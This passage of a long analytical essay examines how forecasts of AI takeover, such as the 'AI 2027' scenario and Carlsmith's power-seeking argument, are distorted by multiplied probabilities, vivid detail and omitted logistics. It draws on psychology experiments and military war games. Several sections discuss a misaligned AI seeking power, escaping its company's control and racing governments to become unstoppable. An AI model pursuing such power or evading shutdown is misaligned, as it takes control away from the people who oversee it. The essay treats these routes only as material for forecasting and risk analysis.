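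Running costs matter most to the result, and they are hard to check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs, then estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years. Cheap AGI would therefore need algorithms that use far less computation than they estimated for the brain. Falling prices for today's models are encouraging, but nobody can tell what a system able to do nearly all human work would cost until one exists.

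The result depends heavily on these judgments. If the first three conditions each had a 90% chance and the other seven stayed the same, the overall probability would be about 8%, roughly twenty times higher.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They deny having ignored other paths or treated the conditions as independent. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, assumes that the earlier conditions hold, and they would give a much lower figure otherwise. Even 46% may be too low. If AGI can run for under $25 an hour, it probably needs fairly little hardware, and they say manufacturing would then be easy.

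Their list also includes five kinds of events that could slow AGI down but none that could speed it up. For example, an arms race might bring in enormous public funding, or an early, expensive AGI might find a cheaper design. If such a surprise had a 5% chance of delivering transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date, the total probability would rise to about 5%, more than ten times the published figure.

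Even if 0.4% were right, it would not be the probability of the *AI 2027* ending. OpenBrain loses control of an AI inside its datacentres, before cheap robots exist, and the company could afford to pay far more than $25 an hour for a superhuman researcher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that cost hardly matters if an AI needs to do something exceptional only once, such as designing a deadly virus. They also think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100, so they are mainly arguing that it will come late, though readers could easily take their headline to mean that it won't come.

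### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online article about this kind of reasoning, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to survive, from an early "free-for-all" to the "endgame" at the convention. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

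By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies them into a small number that reflects the method more than the event.

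Yudkowsky finds three faults in such estimates. First, when people imagine the earlier stages succeeding, they don't raise the probabilities of the later ones enough. A candidate who has won four times against the odds is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the fifth stage should go up. Second, people forget that the outcome may be possible without one of the stages. Third, they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every extra stage lowers the total probability. Someone who gives each stage 80% will reach 33% after five stages, 11% after ten and about 1% after twenty.

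Cautious people can easily commit the last fault. The market's 75% estimate implied chances of roughly 80% and 90% for Trump's two remaining stages, which would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about overconfidence. A forecaster who splits an event with a 50% chance into ten equally likely stages has to give each stage about a 93% chance to keep the overall chance at 50%.

Yudkowsky recommends never multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, which seems too strong. The multiplication is correct if each probability takes the earlier stages into account, and his main example is a single election. Silver's 2% may have been reasonable in 2015, since unlikely things happen. Silver's mistake was to give the late stages 50% without allowing for what Trump's early wins would reveal.

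Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could one day be revived. In a reply printed under Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman objected that he had made his probabilities conditional and had left out alternative routes because he thought one was much more likely than the rest. He wanted to see how the method had performed in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. This is only one person's memory, but it counts against a complete ban on the method.

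### How many premises?

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, met the same problem from the other side, because he was arguing that the danger is real. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over humans. He used six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. People will be able to build advanced AI that makes plans and understands the world well enough to seek power (65%).
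2. They will have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Losing power will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

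He warns that people may fail to update on earlier premises when estimating later ones, that adding premises tends to lower the overall probability, and that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. To test whether the number of premises affected his estimate, he rewrote the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test, as he more or less admits, because he had grown used to the longer version and deliberately kept his numbers consistent. A better test would give the two versions to people who had seen neither.

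Using fewer premises doesn't remove the difficulty, because one broad premise can hide many requirements. Carlsmith notes that an AI seeking power might need laboratories, workers, physical experiments and chip factories that cost billions, and that large facilities are hard to keep secret. Premise 5 covers all of these obstacles with a single probability of 40%. Someone who listed each requirement separately might reach a much lower probability without learning anything new about the world.

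Carlsmith's uncertainty is much larger than the difference between his two versions. His low and high guesses for the six premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also suspects that very specific pictures of the future tend to be wrong.

### More than one route

Even if a long chain of events is unlikely, its outcome can be fairly likely if enough other chains lead to it. Suppose five independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to takeover. The chance that none does is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. Blocking one route completely would only reduce this to 34%.

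The scenarios already discussed reach takeover by different routes. Agent-5 waits for people to hand over the economy, Joshua Clymer's AI starts a war and a pandemic, and Sable works through people who don't know what they are helping. A shortage of robot parts might ruin one plan and barely affect another, so evidence that *AI 2027* underestimates factory delays lowers the probability of that scenario more than the probability of takeover in general.

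But the routes are not independent. They all require a very capable AI that is misaligned and that people fail to stop. Suppose there is a 25% chance that such an AI exists, and each of the five routes then has a 40% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 23%. Adding more routes could never raise it above 25%. Friction therefore lowers the overall chance most when it affects something that every route requires.

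Listing routes can mislead as badly as listing stages. Someone who lists 20 routes, treats them as independent and gives each a seemingly modest 10% chance of success will calculate an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. But many of the routes may be variations on the same plan, and 10% may be far too high for most of them.

### A race between a threat and a response

Whether friction prevents a catastrophe also depends on who else it slows. In a simple hypothetical race, whoever finishes first wins. A misaligned AI needs 12 months to become unstoppable, in six steps of two months each. Governments need 18 months to build a system that could shut it down, in two steps of nine months each.

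| Delay | AI ready | Governments ready | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 18 | AI |
| 9 months for each side | Month 21 | Month 27 | AI |
| 50% longer for each side | Month 18 | Month 27 | AI |
| 2 months for every step | Month 24 | Month 22 | Governments |

If both sides lose the same number of months, the AI still wins by six months, only later. Making everything 50% slower doesn't change the winner either. But if every step takes two extra months, the AI loses 12 months and the governments lose four, which reverses the result. If the governments instead needed six separate approvals and the AI only two, the same delay per step would put the governments even further behind.

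Random delays can also change the winner, even if they are equal on average. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of losing 12 months and otherwise loses none. The governments win if only the AI is delayed, which happens a quarter of the time when the delays are independent. If one cause, such as a war that closes the ports, delays both sides together, the AI wins every time.

The lognormal steps from earlier produce a similar result. With σ = 0.8 for every step on both sides, the AI's median finish is about month 29 and the governments' is about month 39. The governments win roughly one race in three, although they would always lose in a story where every step took its most likely duration.

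A delay that affects both sides equally can also matter when an outside event has a fixed date. Suppose an election in month 20 brings in a president who has promised to shut the datacentres down and can do so at once. With no delays, the AI is already unstoppable by then. If both sides lose nine months, the AI doesn't become unstoppable until month 21, so the new president can shut the datacentres down in time.

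All these examples assume that the AI and the governments start at the same time, but governments may not act until something alarms them. Suppose nobody responds until a leak occurs when the AI is two-thirds of the way through its plan. Delays to the plan after the leak give governments more time to respond, but delays before it only make the leak and everything that follows happen later.

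## Experiments on how detail and omission distort judgment

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how added detail makes a prediction more convincing and how people overlook setbacks nobody has mentioned. Most of their experiments used short puzzles and student volunteers, so applying the results to a long story about AI requires care.

### The Linda problem

The best-known puzzle is about an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second of these can't be more probable than the first, because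 every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Of 88 students with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller higher. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in subjects such as probability.

Tversky and Kahneman think people judged how well each statement matched Linda and treated that match as a probability. When a separate group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each category, 85% put feminist first, feminist bank teller second and bank teller last. When people were told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the probabilities in the right order.

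Several attempts to make the logic obvious did not eliminate the error. With only the two statements to compare, 85% of 142 students still chose "feminist bank teller" as more probable. Changing the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist reduced the error rate to 57%, and offering a choice of $10 bets reduced it to 56%. Statistical training first made a difference when 64 graduate students rated the two statements on a simple scale, but 36% of them still got it wrong.

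The training helped only when people could easily see that one statement contained the other. Readers of a scenario rarely can, because the text gives only the detailed version, without a shorter one to compare it with.

### Forecasters and an invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman ran the experiment most like an AI scenario at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. They split 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, into groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

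The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.) The forecasters rated the more demanding prediction over three times as likely.

Other questions produced smaller gaps. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and gave the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that anyone imagining such a large fall would already think of high prices, so mentioning them added little. In a similar test, students gave a 2.2% chance to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to such a flood caused by a California earthquake.

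Adding a motive to an event can make it seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. In another experiment, 171 students read about Mr P., a businessman under police investigation, and ranked several things the police might conclude by how likely they were. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has the most effect when it is plausible but doesn't come to mind straight away.

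*AI 2027* contains many causes of this kind. For example, a reader may doubt that two governments would lift the permit rules for robot factories, but accept it after reading that their AIs warned of an arms race, even though that warning is only one possible reason for lifting the rules.

The Istanbul result could also mean that the first group hadn't thought of Poland and gave too low a number, in which case the extra detail told the second group something useful. Each forecaster saw only one of the questions, so none contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, but both estimates were below half a percent, so that doesn't show which was wrong either.

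A detailed scenario might correct a reader who had underestimated a danger. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main way of estimating probability, partly because a plan's success makes a more convincing story than its failure. Each step towards success seems likely, while the plan can fail in many different ways that each seem unlikely, even if the failures are just as probable in total. This applies both to a company's plan to open a factory and to an AI's plan to take over.

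### What people mean by "probable"

In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue that many people who get the Linda problem wrong are giving a sensible answer to a different question. People normally assume that whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. But if "probability" has its mathematical meaning, Linda's politics are irrelevant, because a feminist bank teller can't be more probable than a bank teller, whatever Linda is like. In their account, people therefore choose an everyday meaning that makes the description relevant, such as plausibility.

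Hertwig and Gigerenzer first gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual error. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke little German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had made the error gave no mathematical explanation. This is weak evidence because the group was small and the students explained the word after answering, so they may have been justifying their choice.

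Students in Salzburg read about 200 women who matched Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Only 3 of 23 made the error of giving the feminist bank tellers the higher number. In another version, Linda was picked at random from the 200 women, and the students estimated probabilities instead. Of these 24 students, 16 made the error. Both versions mentioned the group of women, so it was asking "how many" that mostly prevented the error.

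Tversky and Kahneman found in 1983 that students made fewer errors about combined conditions when asked for numbers of people instead of percentages. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of 147 students gave a higher one. When the question was about numbers of men out of 100, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating how many met both conditions. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting individuals helps people to picture one group inside another.

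They also found the error in a bet that didn't mention probability. Students chose a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it appeared during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence could appear only if the shorter one did too, but 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it.

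Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the students may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens in any order, in which case the longer option would be better. Some may have, but the instructions said the sequence had to appear on successive rolls. A misunderstanding of the word "probability" can't explain this result, though it probably explains part of the Linda result.

The dispute matters for surveys about AI because a respondent who calls *AI 2027* probable may only mean that each event follows believably from the last. That may be a fair description of the story, but it would be a mistake to convert it into a probability, such as 60%, and plan around that number.

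### A joint test and a replication

The word "and" may also cause confusion. If you invite friends and colleagues to a party, you invite everyone who is either a friend or a colleague. Someone who reads "bank tellers and feminists" this way would be right to give a higher number than for bank tellers alone. Ralph Hertwig thought this explained why the error sometimes appeared even when people estimated numbers. Daniel Kahneman disagreed, and they designed experiments together to test Hertwig's explanation.

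*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether clearer wording would remove the conjunction error. Hertwig predicted that it would, Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't, and Barbara Mellers collected the data and acted as referee. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description, which was either "bank tellers", "bank tellers and feminists" or the clumsier but clearer "bank tellers and are feminists".

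Hertwig and Kahneman were each right some of the time. In the first experiment, participants also estimated the number of high school teachers, and they made the error with both wordings. For the second, Hertwig proposed removing the teachers, and the error disappeared with the clearer wording. For the third, Kahneman proposed adding five other categories and having people rank them all before estimating, and the error came back with both wordings.

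Kahneman and Hertwig both concluded that people are more likely to make the error when they compare one category with another. Kahneman thought that a description on its own encourages people to analyse it. Hertwig pointed out that in the third experiment the extra categories had lowered the estimates for bank tellers but hardly changed those for the clearer combined wording, so the choice of categories could make the error appear or disappear.

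Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people. They registered their predictions and methods in advance. As in the second joint experiment, participants saw no other categories, but the error appeared with both wordings.

| Average estimate out of 100 people like Linda | Other categories shown | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
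|---|---|---|---|---|
| First joint experiment | 1 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Second joint experiment | 0 | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| Third joint experiment | 5 | 14 | 26 | 23 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 0 | 10 | 19 | 20 |

The replication is much larger than any of the joint experiments, and its result counts against both explanations of the second one. Estimates were nearly twice as high when "feminists" was added, even though the wording was clear and people had nothing to compare.

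But the same participants didn't make the error about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18 out of 100 people like him were Republicans and 15 were Republicans and artists. In the joint experiments, people had made the error about James in some versions but not in others. So a fitting detail doesn't always raise people's estimates, and subtracting a standard percentage from a scenario's estimated probability can't correct for its vividness. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the 80% and 90% error rates don't show how often people make such mistakes in daily life.

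A preference for detail is sometimes reasonable. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, asked 390 people to judge the plausibility of rules that a computer had learned from data. Across nearly 3,000 judgments, they showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they preferred longer ones. The rules had the form "if A and B, then C", and an extra condition can make such a rule more accurate by narrowing the cases it covers. The same is true of a scenario that says what would follow if AI took over coding in March 2027, but its conditions become a problem when readers forget that the outcome depends on them.

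### Picturing an outcome

A story also helps people picture an outcome, which can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning.

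In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but both groups predicted similar records. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference, so Carroll suggests that an event seems likelier simply because it has become easier to imagine.

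If this happens to readers of *AI 2027*, its hopeful ending might offset some of the effect of the dark one, since readers picture humans keeping control as well as losing it. But both endings share the same account of 2027 and include a rapid build-up of robots, and neither includes a year in which very little happens because electrical transformers arrive late. Whichever ending readers prefer, they have spent a long time imagining rapid AI progress.

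### Details as burdens

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the Poland experiment to stories about future technology long before *AI 2027*. In *Burdensome Details* (2007), he asks how the forecasters in Istanbul could have avoided the error when none of them saw both questions. He thinks the word "and" should have alarmed them and led them to divide their estimate by at least four. They could also have looked for other reasons the two countries might suspend relations.

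He suggests adding up improbabilities instead of averaging them. Suppose one claim has a 1 in 2 chance of being true and another has a 1 in 16 chance. In the units that he uses, called bits, each halving of the probability counts as one, so the claims score 1 and 4. Together they score 5, or 1 in 32. Someone who averages the two impressions will think that the plausible claim makes up for the implausible one. (As when multiplying probabilities, the second score has to take the first claim into account.)

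The essay's example is a story about a war fought with nanotechnology, which begins when China refuses to follow an arms control agreement. Yudkowsky wants the reader to ask how the author knows it will be China. The same question applies to *AI 2027*. Nobody can know that a committee will vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and evidence that AI research is getting faster doesn't make that exact vote more likely.

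But a wrong detail seriously weakens a scenario only if the outcome depends on it. If the war would follow whichever country refused, it hardly matters that the author chose China. In *AI 2027*, the committee's exact vote matters much less than its decision to continue.

Another limitation of questioning every detail is that it tests only what the author wrote. A reader could check every sentence about the robot factories without noticing that the author never mentions repairs.

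### Plans without setbacks

People often leave setbacks out of their own plans. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students how long they would take to finish their honours theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only about 30% finished within the time they had predicted. Even their average estimate for if everything went as badly as possible, 48.6 days, was about a week too short.

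In the planning fallacy, people expect their own project to finish sooner than similar projects usually do. Buehler and his colleagues found that people mostly thought about how the work ahead would go and paid little attention to how long earlier work had taken. They also found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's.

That last result limits how far the planning fallacy applies to AI scenarios. *AI 2027* forecasts other people's projects. A company that announces an opening date for its datacentre is predicting its own work, and a forecaster who copies that date into a scenario copies the company's optimism too. Outside forecasters may still imagine a plan going smoothly, but the thesis experiment doesn't show that they do.

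Listing the parts of a task before estimating how long it will take, which psychologists call unpacking, can reduce the error. Kruger and Evans (2004) tested this in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, using everyday tasks such as holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. People who listed the parts first gave longer estimates, and for the document and the food their estimates were also less biased. Unpacking helped more with complicated tasks than with simple ones. Building a robot factory is far more complicated than preparing food, so unpacking should help more there, although people can list only the problems they know about.

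### Why a list changes the estimate

Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered an explanation in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself. Each description, such as "the datacentre opens late", brings some amount of evidence to mind, which they call its support. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative B, then:

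judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into parts usually increases its total support, because people think of evidence for each part that they would otherwise have missed. Suppose "the datacentre opens on time" and "the datacentre opens late" each have a support of 4. The judged probability of a late opening is then 4/8, or 50%. Splitting the late opening into a late transformer, a late permit and any other delay, each with a support of 2, raises its total support to 6 and its judged probability to 6/10, or 60%, although nothing about the datacentre has changed.

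Tversky and Koehler found that students gave natural causes of death a higher total probability when they judged the causes separately. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave them an average probability of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

The theory also fits the more charitable explanation of the Poland experiment. "Suspension of relations" includes a suspension for any reason, including an invasion of Poland, but a forecaster may not think of every possible reason.

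Listing possibilities makes an estimate more accurate if people had overlooked real ones, as they seem to do when planning their own work. But a critic who lists 20 things that could delay a datacentre can push a reader's estimate of the delay too high, and an author who lists 20 routes to takeover can do the same to a reader's estimate of the chance of takeover. A fair test would list the delays and the routes to takeover with equal care.

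Giving the probability of each route may have the opposite effect. In earlier experiments, people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every route to it. Someone who sees only small numbers may forget that several unlikely routes can together make an outcome fairly likely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original data in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. Most readers may therefore be less prone to this error than the averages suggest.

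### Experts who work through scenarios

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes scenario exercises he ran with some of the experts whose political forecasts he had collected over two decades. The experts considered possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan in increasing detail. As they divided the possibilities into more specific scenarios, the probabilities they assigned added up to more than 1, which can't be right when only one of the futures can happen.

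Experts who drew on many different ideas generally made better forecasts than those who relied on one big theory, but they were more prone to this because they could see how almost any story might come true. Readers who try to correct *AI 2027* by reading ten alternatives risk the same error. The alternatives may bring neglected possibilities to mind, but readers still have to make the probabilities add up.

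Scenario exercises can also improve judgment. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) found that business students generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is useful because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf's *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) found that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and also reported better decisions.

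These results are compatible with Tetlock's. Someone can become less sure of a single forecast, which is often an improvement, and still give too much probability to each of the alternatives. Participants in the favourable experiments also compared several futures, whereas a person who reads only *AI 2027* gets one account of how fast AI develops, with two endings, and has no particular reason to widen their range of dates.

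### Testing the effect on readers of AI scenarios

People who read AI scenarios spend much longer on the text than the students who read about Linda did, and unlike those students, they can look up its claims and often know what its critics think. The care Tversky and Kahneman took in describing Linda was no evidence about her job, but detail in a scenario can give readers good reason to trust its author. Romeo Dean's chip forecast, for example, contains production figures that a reader can check, and an author who gets those right may deserve more confidence on related questions.

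An AI scenario has hundreds of details, compared with one in the Poland question, and readers can't check most of them against past experience. The effect may not grow with the number of details, since a long story also gives people more to disagree with.

An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning people to read one of three texts and then estimate the chance of an AI takeover by 2030. The first group would read a plain definition of a takeover, and the second would read the race ending of *AI 2027*. The third would read the same ending with delayed parts, repairs and permit disputes added, but with the takeover still happening by 2030. If the third group gave the highest probability, the setbacks would have made the story more persuasive even though they made it less likely. Asking each group how many of 100 possible futures would include a takeover by 2030 would reduce confusion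 over what "probable" means.

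## What war games show about missing logistics

Many war game designers leave out supply, as AI forecasters do, although generals have worried about friction for much longer. Generals rehearse their plans in these games, where an opponent tries to wreck the plan and an umpire decides what happens. The games ought to expose missing fuel and broken trucks better than a story written at a desk.

### Friction and better technology

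In *On War*, Clausewitz explains friction with the example of a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of his journey, four or five leagues on a good road, before night. But the next station has no fresh horses, or only bad ones. Then he meets hills, rough roads and darkness, and is glad to find even a miserable room. An army faces more friction because any one of its members can delay the rest. Rain can also lengthen a battalion's march from three hours to eight.

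Clausewitz thinks a commander with an iron will can force his way past the obstacles, but wears out his army in doing so. He thinks experience helps more, because it teaches a general not to expect precise results.

Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, argues that technology won't get rid of friction, although some American officers in the 1990s hoped that sensors and computers would let commanders see everything on a battlefield. His main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, which he had studied for an official survey of the air campaign. The American-led coalition had satellites, stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs, but on the second and third nights low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned stealth strikes. Some bombers turned back because they couldn't find their refueling tankers. In the last days of the war, planners had identified fewer than half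 of the sites where Iraq was working on nuclear weapons.

Iraq suffered far more friction. When two of its brigades tried to move south by night, coalition aircraft stopped them before they reached the Saudi border. Watts concludes that the balance of friction between opponents matters more than the total amount. A side that loses tankers in the clouds can still win easily if its enemy can't move.

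It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. Watts traces friction to whatever stops people from thinking clearly and acting effectively, and an AI wouldn't get frightened or tired. But a more intelligent pilot would still have faced the same cloud over Baghdad. Clausewitz's 1812 list of eight sources of friction includes the difficulty of keeping an army supplied, which greater intelligence can reduce but not eliminate. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024) suggests that new sensors, networks and autonomous machines reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and perhaps add new ones. For example, a robot needs batteries and spare parts, even though it doesn't need sleep.

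### How a game represents supply

In a war game, people make decisions in an imaginary conflict and then deal with the consequences. No real troops or ships move. Experts may judge the result of each move, or an umpire may determine it with dice and probability tables.

The simplest way to treat supply in a war game is to assume that every unit has enough. For more realism, a designer can add a rule that units fight less well far from a depot. Counting the trucks, fuel and shells takes the most time and effort, but it can change the result completely.

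Alex Vershinin, an American officer who worked on military simulations, gives an example in *Feeding the Bear* (War on the Rocks, 2021). A truck takes an hour to load and an hour to unload, and drives at 45 miles an hour. If the troops are 45 miles from the depot, a round trip takes four hours, so the truck can make three trips in a 12-hour day. At 90 miles it can make two, and at 180 miles only one. An army with just enough trucks at 45 miles therefore gets two-thirds of what it needs at 90 miles and one-third at 180.

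Ammunition makes this worse. A Russian field army in 2021 had roughly 56 to 90 rocket launchers, and reloading each one took a truckload of rockets. Replacing one volley from all of them could occupy about half of the general cargo trucks in the brigade that supplied the army.

Designers can represent repair with a failure rate. Suppose a helicopter engine runs for 300 hours on average before mechanics have to remove it. A fleet of 100 single-engine helicopters, each flying three hours a day, then loses one engine a day. If the fleet has 20 spares and the depot takes six weeks to repair an engine, the spares run out after 20 days, and from then on nearly every failure grounds a helicopter. Players in a game that covers only the first two weeks will never see the shortage.

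*LOGWAR 15* (Donnelly, Garlasco and colleagues, 2016) describes a game built around logistical detail. For three days in July 2015, 71 participants dealt with a humanitarian emergency in an invented South Pacific country. The designers had prepared data on medical supplies, ports, airfields and engines for helicopters and vehicles. Players found that combat troops needed the same helicopters that were delivering aid, and that organisations often didn't know what equipment the others could offer. Someone could have listed every helicopter beforehand and still missed the competing demand, because it appeared only when two groups wanted the same aircraft.

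### Why designers leave it out

The most obvious reason war games leave out logistics is playing time. According to *Logistics Simulation for Long Duration Logistics Wargames* (Cardenas, 2016), designers of short games considered logistics irrelevant and wrongly assumed forces would be fully supported throughout. Training has the same problem. The U.S. Army's *Beyond the CPX-Functional* explains that simulations squeeze logistics into the few days available, which leaves some commanders with unrealistic expectations of what their supply units can do.

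*Wargames Keep Warning Us About Congested Logistics* (Welch, 2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, draws on more than a hundred logistics games and tabletop exercises over about six years. Katherine Welch, who advises American defence leaders, reports that designers of broader games often simplify supply "to preserve tempo". They model missiles and intelligence in detail and treat logistics as background, even though logistics may determine how fast anything can happen.

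What a game can leave out also depends on the sponsor's question. If an air force wants to know whether its new fighter can beat the enemy's, the designer can reasonably assume that the fighter has fuel. But it would be a mistake to cite that game later as evidence that the air force would win a war.

Sponsors can also want a particular answer. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023) cites officials who said that some designers may avoid results that would embarrass the sponsor. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a game to promote systems it was selling.

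The third obstacle is missing data, because outside designers often can't get classified information. GAO heard of one research centre that knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to judge the players' moves properly. This probably affects logistics more than most subjects, because governments tend to keep secret how many missiles and spare parts they have.

Some war games now include supply problems. Williamson writes in *The Elevation of Logistics in Joint Wargaming* that planners used to "hand-wave" supply, but players in the top US military officer's annual war game now have to deal with blocked routes and damaged infrastructure. In May 2022 the US Navy held a game with more than 200 people about supplying forces under attack in the Pacific. The conclusion was that the most useful investments were those that gave commanders more flexibility, and that many of them were fairly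 cheap.

Welch is less encouraged. She writes that the same weaknesses turn up in repeated games but rarely change how the armed forces are organised or what they plan, because no single body has been responsible for acting on them. Congress assigned some of that responsibility in its defence legislation for 2026. An article from NDU Press (2024), the publisher of America's National Defense University, similarly argues that the services committed to new ways of fighting without fully considering whether anyone could supply them. Readers of a scenario that includes delays may likewise not plan for them.

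### Three days to the Baltic capitals

RAND ran a series of games in 2014 and 2015 to find out what NATO would need in the Baltic region to deter a Russian invasion of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In the games, Russian forces typically overran the three countries within about three days. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) proposed permanently stationing several armoured brigades in the region.

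Vershinin agreed that Russia had enough tanks and guns to take the Baltic states, but disputed the timetable. He calculated that Russian trucks could supply an army only about 90 miles beyond its depots. The army would then have to pause for two or three days to set up railheads and bring supplies forward, during which NATO could send reinforcements. Destroying a few railway bridges would make the pause longer.

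He published this in November 2021. Three months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its army had supply problems almost from the start. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), RAND gamers Gentile, Jackson and colleagues compare their Baltic games with the war and accept that those problems raise doubts about whether Russia could have supplied a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals.

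The invasion wasn't a clean test of Vershinin's calculation, because trucks were only part of Russia's trouble. Russia also planned badly, expecting Ukrainian resistance to collapse and not organising its army for a long fight. RAND's war gamers had assumed that Russia would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO, and they had expected its troops to be better equipped and trained than they were.

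Leaving out Russian supply problems may have been reasonable for RAND's purpose. A planner who overestimates an attacker buys too many defences, which is usually less harmful than buying too few. But the three-day result isn't a reliable estimate of how long an invasion would take, because it doesn't account for the trucks needed to supply the troops.

Marine Corps University ran another game in the two weeks before the invasion of Ukraine. *The Wargame Before the War*, written for War on the Rocks by three of the people who ran and played it, compares the game with the first five days of the real war. Many of Russia's moves in the game closely matched its real ones, including the routes of attack in the east and out of Crimea. But in the game Russia had destroyed almost all of Ukraine's air force by the third day, while in the real war that air force was still flying on the fifth. The Russian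 players had wanted a longer bombardment before sending in ground troops, and attacked early only because the game was running out of time.

The game stopped after three days of simulated war, so it couldn't show shortages that would appear in the third week. The players thought Russia would probably learn from the early fighting and renew its advance. Instead, Russia gave up its attack on Kyiv within six weeks.

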